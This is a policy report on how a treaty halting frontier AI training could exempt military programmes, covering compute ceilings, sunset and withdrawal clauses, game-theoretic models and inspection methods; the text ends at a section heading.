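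### Which work counts

Post-training should count towards the ceiling. The MIRI draft limits it to 10²³ FLOP per run, but a ministry could post-train the same model ten times, using just under 10²³ FLOP each time, for a total of almost 10²⁴. Drafters should count all the training that a model and its earlier versions have received since the halt began.

Ordinary inference should not count toward the ceiling, or the military would use up its allowance by having models answer questions. Inference that generates training data or takes place during reinforcement learning should count. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, but doesn't specifically mention the computing used to generate data beforehand.

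Computing that contractors do for a ministry should count toward the ministry's ceiling. Otherwise the ministry could get around the ceiling by ordering models from several companies. Companies will object that they can't know how much of the ceiling others have used, so the ministry should have to assign each contractor a fixed share in advance.

The treaty should also confine exempt training to named sites, so that any large training run elsewhere is a violation, whatever its purpose. The sites can be declared confidentially if a ministry doesn't want to publish them. The 1991 START treaty included a classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms. START also barred both countries from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch facilities, which made monitoring easier. For the same reason, a ministry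 should keep exempt training apart from its other secret computing.

### How a fixed ceiling loosens

A fixed ceiling would not stop AI progress, as Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), because algorithms and data would keep improving. If they improve by a factor of *g* each year, a limit has to change as follows to hold capability steady:

limit after *t* years = starting limit ÷ *gᵗ*

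If training efficiency triples each year, a training run at a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. To hold capability at the original level, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP by then.

The right value of *g* is very uncertain. According to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the threefold estimate from 2024 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also attributes a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, based on the falling price of running models after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. This supports the 2024 estimate, but the cost of running a model can fall for reasons that don't make training cheaper.

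Some estimates are much lower or higher. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the yearly fall in the least computing any model has needed to reach each level of capability. The figure of 60 depends on subjective weights for the different levels. It measures how fast developers catch up with a level someone else has reached, which may be easier than advancing the frontier.

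The author calculated how four rates would affect a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how long 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would take to reach the reduced limit. That is the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly improvement | What a fixed 10²⁴ buys after two years, in starting terms | Limit that holds capability steady | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
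| 1.6-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 23 months |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 weeks |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 12 hours |

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that training efficiency improves threefold to 60-fold a year. At the 60-fold rate, a ceiling would be almost useless within two years. If the parties left it unchanged, a lawful training run could by then achieve as much as a run seven times the size of Grok 4's would have at the start. If they lowered it to hold capability steady, a single H100 could exceed it in about eight days. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

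Even at slower rates, lowering the limit makes secret violations harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think controls on declared and newly made chips would keep working as the limit fell, but the search for hidden clusters would fail. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, while the 80 H100s in the earlier example draw about 0.11 megawatts.

A halt might slow algorithmic progress if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, past gains depended on ever larger training runs. An exempt programme should also have to obey the halt's limits on research. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of this progress may come from better data, which a ban on algorithm research would not necessarily stop.

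Ho and colleagues compared models trained with similar amounts of computing and found that capability rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year on their scale, although estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. Capability at the frontier as a whole rose by about 0.55 units a year. If the median held under a halt, a fixed ceiling on computing would slow a military programme's progress by only about a quarter.

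*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two ways to keep a limit up to date. Regulators can revise it when they think necessary, or it can change automatically under a set rule. An automatic cut suits a military ceiling better, because a ministry would otherwise resist every reduction and a single government might be able to block it. A cut of two-thirds each year would match the threefold estimate.

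The parties would also need a way to correct the rate. The MIRI draft lets its technical body test models that developers have trained within the limits, to learn how capable a model a given amount of computing can now produce. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP began to match older ones trained with 10²⁴ sooner than expected, the body could cut the ceiling faster. But a ministry could keep its best methods out of the tested models, so low scores would be weak grounds for slowing the cuts.

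Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold over time, for example if society gets better at handling the risks. A military ceiling should rise only by formal amendment, because a mistaken increase is hard to reverse. Even if the parties lower the limit again, the ministry will still have any model it trained under the higher one.

### The proposal for limits on military AI alone

Two researchers at the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have proposed computing limits specifically for military AI. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that limits on general-purpose AI are contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and competition. They think limits on military systems alone may be more achievable. Under their proposal, countries would monitor and verify the computing used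 to develop military AI, much as they monitor nuclear activity.

The proposal depends on the hypothesis that computing "exhibits a stronger correlation with specific risk factors" in military applications than in AI generally. Fujimoto and Benz offer no data for this. They call for research on how computing affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning, and say a computing limit could support an arms-control agreement if the research confirms the link.

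The experiments the paper cites elsewhere don't establish the link and may count slightly against it. In one, five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, including both GPT-4 and Llama 2, even though GPT-4 took about 25 times as much computing to train as the largest Llama 2 model. A later study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Neither study set out to measure the effect of training compute, so this evidence is weak.

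There is reason to doubt the hypothesis for weapons. A model that recognises vehicles from a drone needs far less training than a chatbot, yet it could select the wrong target and kill people. The hypothesis is more plausible for strategic planning, which relies on general abilities that tend to grow with computing. But a general planning model is hard to distinguish from a civilian one, so a limit on military planning models would also require a limit on civilian models.

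Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that software is intangible, that civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that New START's expiry shows how difficult arms control has become. They write that the time for arms control on AI "may not be now", and that states could begin with confidence-building measures. A halt would solve one problem with their proposal, because an army could not escape a military limit by buying a larger model that a company had just trained. But until someone tests the hypothesis, drafters should not use it to justify a higher or lower number for the military than for everyone else.

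### How a ceiling could fail

A ministry could split one large training run into several below the limit, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this to "structuring", in which money launderers divide a large payment into small ones. A cloud company can detect splitting across its own data centres fairly easily, but detecting it across several companies would require them to share information. The likely sign is a series of runs just under the limit that use the same code, data or starting weights.

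Spreading a training run over more chips doesn't necessarily make it harder to detect. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which chips regularly save a snapshot of the model they are training, and inspectors check a random sample of chips. Using more chips for less time each leaves the total number of snapshots unchanged, so the chance of finding at least one does not fall. This works only for chips that inspectors can sample, and inspectors would also have to recognise that snapshots from separate, apparently lawful runs belong to the same model.

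**Relabelling training as inference.** A ministry could report the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning as ordinary inference. If those answers took 80% of the computing, a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would fit under a limit of 10²⁴. Two signs of this would be a very large volume of answers that no user had requested and a change in the weights of a model that was supposed to be frozen. The ministry could make such a change detectable by registering a digital fingerprint of each approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.

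**Borrowing an ally's cluster.** After the First World War, the Versailles treaty forbade Germany to have tanks or military aircraft, so its army secretly trained crews and tested equipment in the Soviet Union. A ministry could similarly send its code to an ally with a spare allowance, or to a state outside the halt. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and would hold each state responsible for its part. Signs of borrowing would include an ally reporting more training than its forces seem to need, or a ministry starting to use a model that matches none of its declared runs. Counting the run against both states' totals would remove the advantage of using an ally's allowance.

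Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The draft doesn't limit this power to reductions. In 30 days, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times the amount used to train GPT-4, and the ministry would keep the resulting model after the emergency ended. Drafters should allow emergency changes only to lower the thresholds. A ministry that keeps thousands of chips connected for training, when training within its ceiling takes fewer than 200, may be preparing to ask for an increase or to train without one.

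### A model clause

The clause below is illustrative and does not come from any treaty or bill. It assumes a halt that uses the thresholds in the MIRI draft, whose Article 4 requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP.

> **Military training**
>
> 1. A Party may train AI models for defence or intelligence without the approval that Article 4 requires, but only at the sites listed in Annex B and within the limits in this Article.
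> 2. No model begun after this Agreement takes effect may receive more than 10²⁴ FLOP of training in total. An older model may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Training of earlier versions counts towards these limits.
> 3. A Party's training under this Article may not exceed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in any calendar year. Unused amounts lapse.
> 4. "Training" includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any inference that produces data or scores for training.
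> 5. Training by a contractor counts as the Party's own. Training on another state's computers counts against both states.
> 6. Every limit in this Article falls by two-thirds each year. The technical body may order a larger reduction. Only an amendment that all Parties accept may raise a limit or slow its reduction.

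## Time limits, renewal and withdrawal

An exemption with an annual ceiling but no end date would let a ministry train up to that ceiling every year for as long as the halt lasted. A sunset clause ends an exemption on a set date unless someone renews it. The evidence on sunsets comes from other treaties and laws, and it is mixed. One exemption in an ozone treaty shrank by 98% in 11 years, while an American surveillance power kept growing through several renewals.

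### The choices in a sunset clause

The right length for an exemption depends on how much a ministry could do before it comes up for renewal. A large training run takes months, so a five-year exemption could cover several generations of models. With a three-month exemption, the ministry would struggle to hire anyone and would always be preparing its next request. A year is a reasonable compromise.

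Whether an exemption expires by default probably matters more than the length of its term. A ministry that wants to keep an expiring exemption has to persuade the parties to renew it, but if the exemption continues until the parties vote to end it, the ministry's government only has to block the vote.

Deciding who may renew an exemption is difficult. A state that can renew its own exemption is close to being the sole judge of whether it qualifies. A legislature is more independent but may have to rely on secret evidence from the ministry that wants the renewal. Other parties to the halt have the strongest reason to refuse, but two rivals might agree to approve each other's requests. A technical body could limit such deals by setting a maximum amount of exempt training that the parties may lower but not raise.

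To renew an exemption, the ministry should also have to prove a claim that outsiders with security clearances could check, such as that existing models had failed at a task. Saying that the threat remains should not be enough, because that is nearly always true.

The rules could also require each renewal to allow less training compute than the last. The allowance would have to fall by more than two-thirds a year, because a two-thirds cut would only offset a threefold annual gain from better methods.

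A late expiry does much less good than an early one, because the ministry keeps whatever it has already trained.

### Ozone exemptions that shrank

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. After a chemical's phase-out date, a country can ask the other parties for an exemption. For most chemicals, it must show that the use is essential, meaning that it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. Makers of asthma inhalers used such exemptions to keep buying CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, for nearly 20 years.

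Critical-use exemptions apply to methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored food. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it in 2005. A country that wanted more had to list each use and the tonnes it needed, usually well ahead. It also had to show that:

- users had no workable alternative
- losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market
- existing stocks would not be enough
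- it was making an effort to develop substitutes

A committee of specialists from several countries checked each request and often recommended less. The parties then approved an amount, normally for one year.

The parties could not agree on the first requests at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold an extra one in March 2004. The United States was the largest applicant. The parties approved about 9,550 tonnes of American use for 2005, equal to 37% of the country's consumption in 1991. The amount fell to about 2,000 tonnes for 2011 and 235 tonnes for 2016, almost all of it for strawberry fields, and the United States requested none for 2017.

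Methyl bromide also has an exemption that nobody reviews. Countries may use any amount for quarantine, such as fumigating timber before export, and only have to report it. This use stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide, while use under the reviewed exemption almost disappeared. The two exemptions are useful to compare because they cover the same chemical under the same treaty, but review may not explain all of the difference. Importing countries often require the gas, and quarantine pests can be hard to kill in other ways.

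The parties also refused some military exemptions. Warplanes and tanks used halon, a gas that puts out fires. When developed countries stopped producing it at the end of 1993, the parties approved no new production for the following year because they judged that alternatives and existing stocks would suffice. Armed forces have since relied largely on stored and recycled halon, much as a defence ministry would rely on existing models during a halt on training.

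### A surveillance power that lasted

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an automatic end date (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025). Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. When members could not agree in late 2023, they used the annual defence bill to extend it to 19 April 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024).

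The next deadline was 20 April 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress extended it by ten days and then by about six weeks. The House had passed a renewal to April 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the House rejected another short extension on 11 June by 218 votes to 198. The law expired the next day.

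Collection continued despite the lapse. A special court approves the surveillance for up to a year at a time, and its existing orders run until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The government has reasoned in the past that an order valid when issued stays in force until it expires, even if the law behind it lapses first, Mondaq notes. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, Banner and Backbone reports. He still wanted a quick renewal because internet companies might start refusing to comply.

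Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met in January. Some supporters hoped to attach it to the defence bill again, but negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Use of the power grew as Congress renewed it. The agencies had 246,073 foreign targets in 2022 and 268,590 in 2023, according to official counts reported by The Record. The estimate for 2025 was 349,823, or 42% more than in 2022. But the FBI's searches of the collected data for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, as the bureau tightened its approval procedures and Congress wrote them into law. The true fall may be smaller, because in March the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without keeping the records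 the law requires, according to IBTimes UK.

### Why one shrank and the other lasted

Unlike the ozone parties, which voted on a number of tonnes, Congress voted on whether Section 702 should exist. A legislator who thought 350,000 targets were too many could not simply vote for 300,000. Ending the whole power seemed dangerous, so members usually renewed it and argued about the conditions.

Specialists could compare a strawberry grower's claims about methyl bromide with results from other farms, but most evidence about surveillance is secret and comes from agencies that want the surveillance to continue. Applicants for methyl bromide also had to look for substitutes, while intelligence agencies mainly had to show that Section 702 was useful. It is useful, and the government claims that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

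These rules explain only part of the difference. Chemical companies and farmers found substitutes for methyl bromide, whereas foreign threats persist. Military AI is more like surveillance, because it is secret and demand for it lasts, so an end date alone probably wouldn't shrink an exemption from a halt. The fall in FBI searches suggests that specific procedures can reduce even a secret practice. A halt should therefore require a vote on how much computing to exempt and a test of whether alternatives exist.

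Drafters should also avoid the gap that kept Section 702 collection going. If a ministry could begin a run on the last day of an exemption and finish it under the old approval, it might train for another year. Every approval, including those for unfinished runs, should end on the same day as the exemption.

### Withdrawal as a last resort

A state that can't renew its exemption could leave the halt altogether. The ABM Treaty on missile defence let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". Several other arms-control treaties use nearly the same words. These treaties leave that judgement to the withdrawing state but require it to give notice and explain its decision.

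| Treaty | Notice | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 3 months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in August 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation |
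| New START | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | None |

North Korea suspended its first notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the notice took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it therefore had only one day left to wait, and many governments still don't accept that it left lawfully. A halt agreement should require a state that suspends or cancels its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

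States can also use the notice period to prepare for activities the treaty bans. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty, which had banned such tests. Under a halt, inspectors should keep their access and the training ban should stay in force until the last day of the notice period.

### What Finke's survey found about exit

Finke's July 2026 paper is the fullest study of how a halt on frontier AI might end. He examined the exit clauses of START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the treaties in the table except the INF Treaty, and the main climate and ozone agreements. He then graded seven possible conditions for relaxing a training limit as low, medium or high on four criteria: whether they track the real risk, whether others can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before.

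None of the treaties specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with individual countries that wanted to leave. A fixed time limit scored high on verification and precedent but low on tracking risk, because the date can arrive before anyone has solved the safety problems. Developers who expect a halt to end might also spend its last months preparing to train.

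Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A state could withdraw with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The withdrawal clause is meant to let members respond if a state outside the halt starts to catch up. Finke would omit it if no outside state could catch up.

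The grades are one researcher's judgements about a small, hand-picked set of treaties. The paper also makes at least one factual error, giving the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three. It doesn't discuss military exemptions, but a state with an exempt programme would have the newest models when the five years ended, so it would gain most from blocking an extension. Its exemption should therefore end well before the halt does.

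### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rivals would keep to a pause if either could cheat. In Gan's scenario, the leader is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, but copying becomes less useful as the gap closes. If only the leader pauses, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

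While the leader and the follower both comply with the halt, the capability gap between them stays the same, but their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating later would therefore catch up faster. It would take 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and restart training.

Each country pays for monitoring, which finds cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month. Two conditions must hold:

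*m* ≥ ξ ÷ *w*  and  *m* ≤ gain from cooperating ÷ cost of monitoring

Here *w* is the response window in months and ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. The first condition sets the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the second sets the maximum each country will pay for. In the main example, ξ is 0.383, the gain is 1.5 and the cost is 27, so the window must be at least 6.9 months. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9.

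That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds through month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A restart takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader, and copies nothing | Never holds |

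Gan chose the gains and costs for illustration and presents the dates as results of those choices, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model also assumes that there are no false alarms and that cheaters never stop. "Cooperation holds" is also a weak standard, because at the minimum level of monitoring a follower that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. By the model's formula, reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, which is more than either country would pay for.

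The model has no exempt programme, so month 18.9 can't be read as a safe length for an exemption. It does help to show how an exemption could shorten the response window. In the simpler version of the model, where research speed is constant, catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* compares copying with the follower's own research. For a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, *u* is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. If the follower lawfully closed half the gap under an exemption, *u* would also halve and *T* would fall to about eight months. If it closed three-fifths, the window would be close to the 6.9-month minimum on the first day.

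In the model, the window shrinks during a pause because the number of chips grows. A halt that also froze chip stocks would remove that cause and make longer exemptions less risky. If stocks keep growing, reviews should become more frequent over time. Long notice periods would also become a problem, because by month 24 of the main example, a cheating follower would catch up with a law-abiding leader before the leader had finished waiting out six months' notice.

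### A worked schedule

The schedule below is the author's own. It assumes that a halt begins on 1 January 2028. A ministry may train with up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first year, and each annual renewal cuts the limit to a sixth of its previous level. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, each cut halves the ministry's effective compute.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The exemption begins, with a limit of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the year |
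| 1 June 2028 | The ministry requests an amount for 2029 and submits its tests of existing models |
| 1 July 2028, then every six months | The technical body compares a rival's likely catch-up time with the time needed to detect cheating and respond |
| 1 September 2028 | The technical body sets the maximum for 2029, at no more than 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1 November 2028 | The parties vote on an amount |
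| 31 December 2028 | All exempt training stops, including unfinished runs, unless the parties voted to renew |
| 1 January 2030 | A second renewal, if the parties approve it, allows no more than 5.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 31 December 2030 | The exemption ends for good, and only a treaty amendment can create another |
| 31 December 2032 | The halt reaches its first end date, if the parties adopt Finke's five years |

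If a six-monthly comparison found that a rival could catch up before the others could respond, exempt training would stop until the parties had fixed the problem, for example by adding inspectors. The second renewal would begin at month 24, after cooperation has failed in Gan's main example, so the parties should refuse it unless they had slowed the growth in chips or made monitoring much cheaper. If an urgent request came between votes, they could call an extra meeting, as the parties to the ozone treaty did in 2004.

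## Reporting and inspection when the work is secret

An exempt programme needs to hide its models, data and targets, while the other parties to a halt need to know that it stays under its ceiling on training compute. Inspectors can often meet both needs by measuring how much compute a ministry uses for training without learning what the models are for. With present tools, they could be fairly confident about the sites a ministry declares, but much less confident that it has no others.

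### What a programme would declare

The schedule below is the author's own. It borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for protective facilities and from New START, under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear forces every six months.

| Subject | Contents | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Location, floor plan, power supply and operator | 90 days before exempt training begins there |
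| Chips | Type, serial number and location | Every six months, and within five days of any transfer |
| Planned runs | Site, dates, FLOP, broad purpose and starting model | 30 days before each run |
| Computing used | FLOP and chip-hours for each run, and the year's total so far | Monthly |

The ministry would send all of this to the halt's technical body. Other governments would see only the number of sites and the total FLOP. A legislative committee at home would also get the full version, so officials would find it harder to give foreign inspectors and their own legislature different figures. "Broad purpose" means a category such as network defence or intelligence analysis. If the ceiling is the same for every category, a ministry gains little by misreporting its category.

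Training code and logs could stay at the site. The ministry would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file. In a dispute, inspectors could examine the file under supervision and confirm that it hadn't changed since the fingerprint was taken. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions a similar signed ledger of developers' code for later audits. A fingerprint can't show that a log was accurate when it was recorded, so inspectors also need their own measurements.

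Penalties should treat mistakes and concealment differently. A ministry that corrected an error within 30 days would have only the missing FLOP counted against its allowance. If inspectors found the error first, the ministry would lose twice that amount from the next year's allowance. An undeclared site, or a run above the limit for a single model, would end the exemption until the parties voted to restore it. The penalties should be automatic, because governments may hesitate to vote against a powerful ally.

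### Checking the totals

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. Inspectors work out how many chip-hours a site could have supplied, subtract the hours whose use they have confirmed, and check whether the remaining hours are enough to violate the agreement.

A training site with 160 H100s has about 350,000 chip-hours in three months. If inspectors confirm that the chips spent 300,000 of those hours on declared runs or switched off, they could have performed about 7 × 10²² FLOP in the other 50,000 hours at 40% utilisation. That is 7% of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the model clause allows for a new model, so the site can't have hidden a large run in those hours.

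Compute accounting is much less effective at a big site that only runs existing models. If inspectors accounted for 95% of a year's chip-hours at a site with 10,000 H100s, the remaining 5% could still perform 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to account for more than 99% to rule out a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

For such sites, Scher and Thiergart favour slow connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the groups can't train together efficiently. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. But a group of 128 H100s could on its own reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven months. A group of 32 would need about two and a half years, and would still have enough memory for a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

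### Satellites, power meters and chip counts

Satellites are ready to use, but they show little beyond a site's location and rough size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the facilities that house about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it searched only for large facilities. Satellites become unreliable below 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 7,000 to 10,000 H100s.

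A power meter at a declared site shows how hard the chips are working. Large training runs draw high, steady power for long periods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware-based tools, rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection. But climate models and other heavy computing can look similar, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings would cause false alarms. Minute-by-minute readings could also show when a headquarters became unusually busy, so a ministry might reasonably offer daily averages or release the detailed readings a few weeks late.

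Inspectors can also count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras to show that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. Because only a few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could compare the serial numbers with production records. A rival would learn from the count how much computing power the ministry has, but nothing about its models.

### Managed access

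Managed access means inspection rules that let a state shield secrets at a sensitive site while showing that no violation takes place there. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has detailed rules of this kind, which *On-Site Inspections*, an American commentary on its protocol, explains paragraph by paragraph:

- The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and limit measurements to what the inspection needs.
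- It may declare restricted areas of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 in total. Inspectors can look into them and set up equipment at the boundary.
- Some inspectors may enter a restricted area for specific tasks if the team credibly shows that it can't do the job from outside.
- The state has the final say on access, but when it restricts access it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance by other means.

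The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar protections. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice. The inspected state can't refuse outright, but it may remove papers, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random. Scher notes that no state has ever demanded such an inspection, and the test-ban treaty is not yet in force. Neither set of rules has therefore been tested in a real dispute at a secret site.

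Managed access would suit a data centre fairly well. Escorts could cover screens and labels while inspectors counted chips, checked cables and picked racks at random to examine. But negotiators shouldn't copy the rule allowing restricted areas of up to 4 square kilometres, because an entire data centre fits easily inside one.

Inspectors should also get access faster than under the test-ban treaty, which gives a state up to 72 hours after they arrive to let them into the inspection area. The draft treaty article in *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, from If Anyone Builds It, allows 24 hours from the call for an inspection and lets officials watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. A majority of the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year. Digital evidence can be destroyed in less than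 24 hours, so inspectors at declared sites would need meters and record-keeping already in place. At an undeclared site, a large cluster would itself be the violation, and it would be hard to remove in a day.

The MIRI draft deals with refusals better than the test-ban treaty does. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body adapt its methods to a site's national-security sensitivity, so a ministry could protect its secrets. If the available methods couldn't give enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off and inspectors would verify this, so the ministry couldn't use secrecy to hide training.

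### The Menzingen experiment

In March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested how to inspect a military site without exposing its secrets. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig 2023) describes a mock inspection at a former Swiss air-defence base, with six inspectors, six hosts and six observers. The imagined treaty barred nuclear weapons from storage sites near the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, so the inspectors had to confirm that there were no nuclear weapons at the base.

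The inspectors gave notice on 6 March but formally named the site only on the morning of 8 March. Under the model rules, the hosts then had an hour to stop large containers and vehicles from leaving. The inspectors walked around the base to check a map of it and asked to enter two of its 32 bunkers. Hosts could cover sensitive objects before the inspectors entered, and could refuse entry to buildings they had declared unsuitable for weapons. If they refused, the inspectors would photograph the outside and record a challenge for a joint commission to consider.

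The teams tried two kinds of radiation measurement on closed containers. In one, they counted neutrons near the container and compared the result with the normal background, a method from New START. In the other, they used a radiation source to examine containers that might have shielding inside. The teams needed to determine only whether a weapon was present, so neither method required the hosts to reveal how one was built.

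The organisers concluded that the approach was workable. But everyone knew the site in advance, the test's script specified which bunkers the inspectors would choose, and nobody was trying to hide a real weapon. The test is good evidence that soldiers and inspectors can follow such procedures, but weak evidence of how often inspectors would catch cheating.

Inspections under a halt could also aim to confirm an absence. At a site that only runs existing models, inspectors need to establish that no training takes place, and they can do that without reading what officers ask the models. This is technically harder than checking that an object is not nuclear, because training emits no signal comparable to the neutrons from nuclear material.

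### Devices that answer yes or no

British and Norwegian researchers have built a device that measures radiation from an object in a closed container and shows only a green or red light to indicate whether the object contains plutonium of a certain type. The device hides the measurements because they could help someone work out a weapon's design. Engineers call such a device an information barrier.

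An AI inspector might read a training run's code and logs and report only whether the run stayed within its limits. Scher describes a similar automated code review that would flag forbidden research without showing inspectors the code. But the AI might make mistakes, and someone might trick it. Inspectors would also need proof that it had examined all the code.

The ministry has to trust that the device won't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to trust that the ministry hasn't rigged it. Scher and Thiergart see the same obstacle to checking a declared run by repeating part of it on neutral computers. They describe the data centre this would require, which both sides would have to consider secure, as "a tall order". Yes-or-no devices for AI are still at the research stage.

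### Records of what the chips did

Software can already tell AI training from other computing work fairly well when the owner cooperates. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against an owner who is trying to disguise the work, which is the case that matters most in a treaty.

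H100s have built-in counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and they offer little protection against tampering by the owner. A secure meter on each chip would be better. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to install it widely. If work began in January 2027, secure meters would be common some time between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, a five-year halt that began in 2028 would be nearly over or finished.

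Equipment outside the chip could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can save snapshots of its memory. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test. Engineers could probably fit it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other tools to interpret the evidence and decide whether the owner had complied.

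Since any of these tools might fail, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of checking. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people. Another 2025 report, by Ben Harack and colleagues, also combines hardware with inspectors and whistleblower protection. Koopmanschap and Barten compared these two reports with six other proposals and found that the eight focus mostly on controlling known chips and less on finding hidden ones.

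### Interviews and whistleblowers

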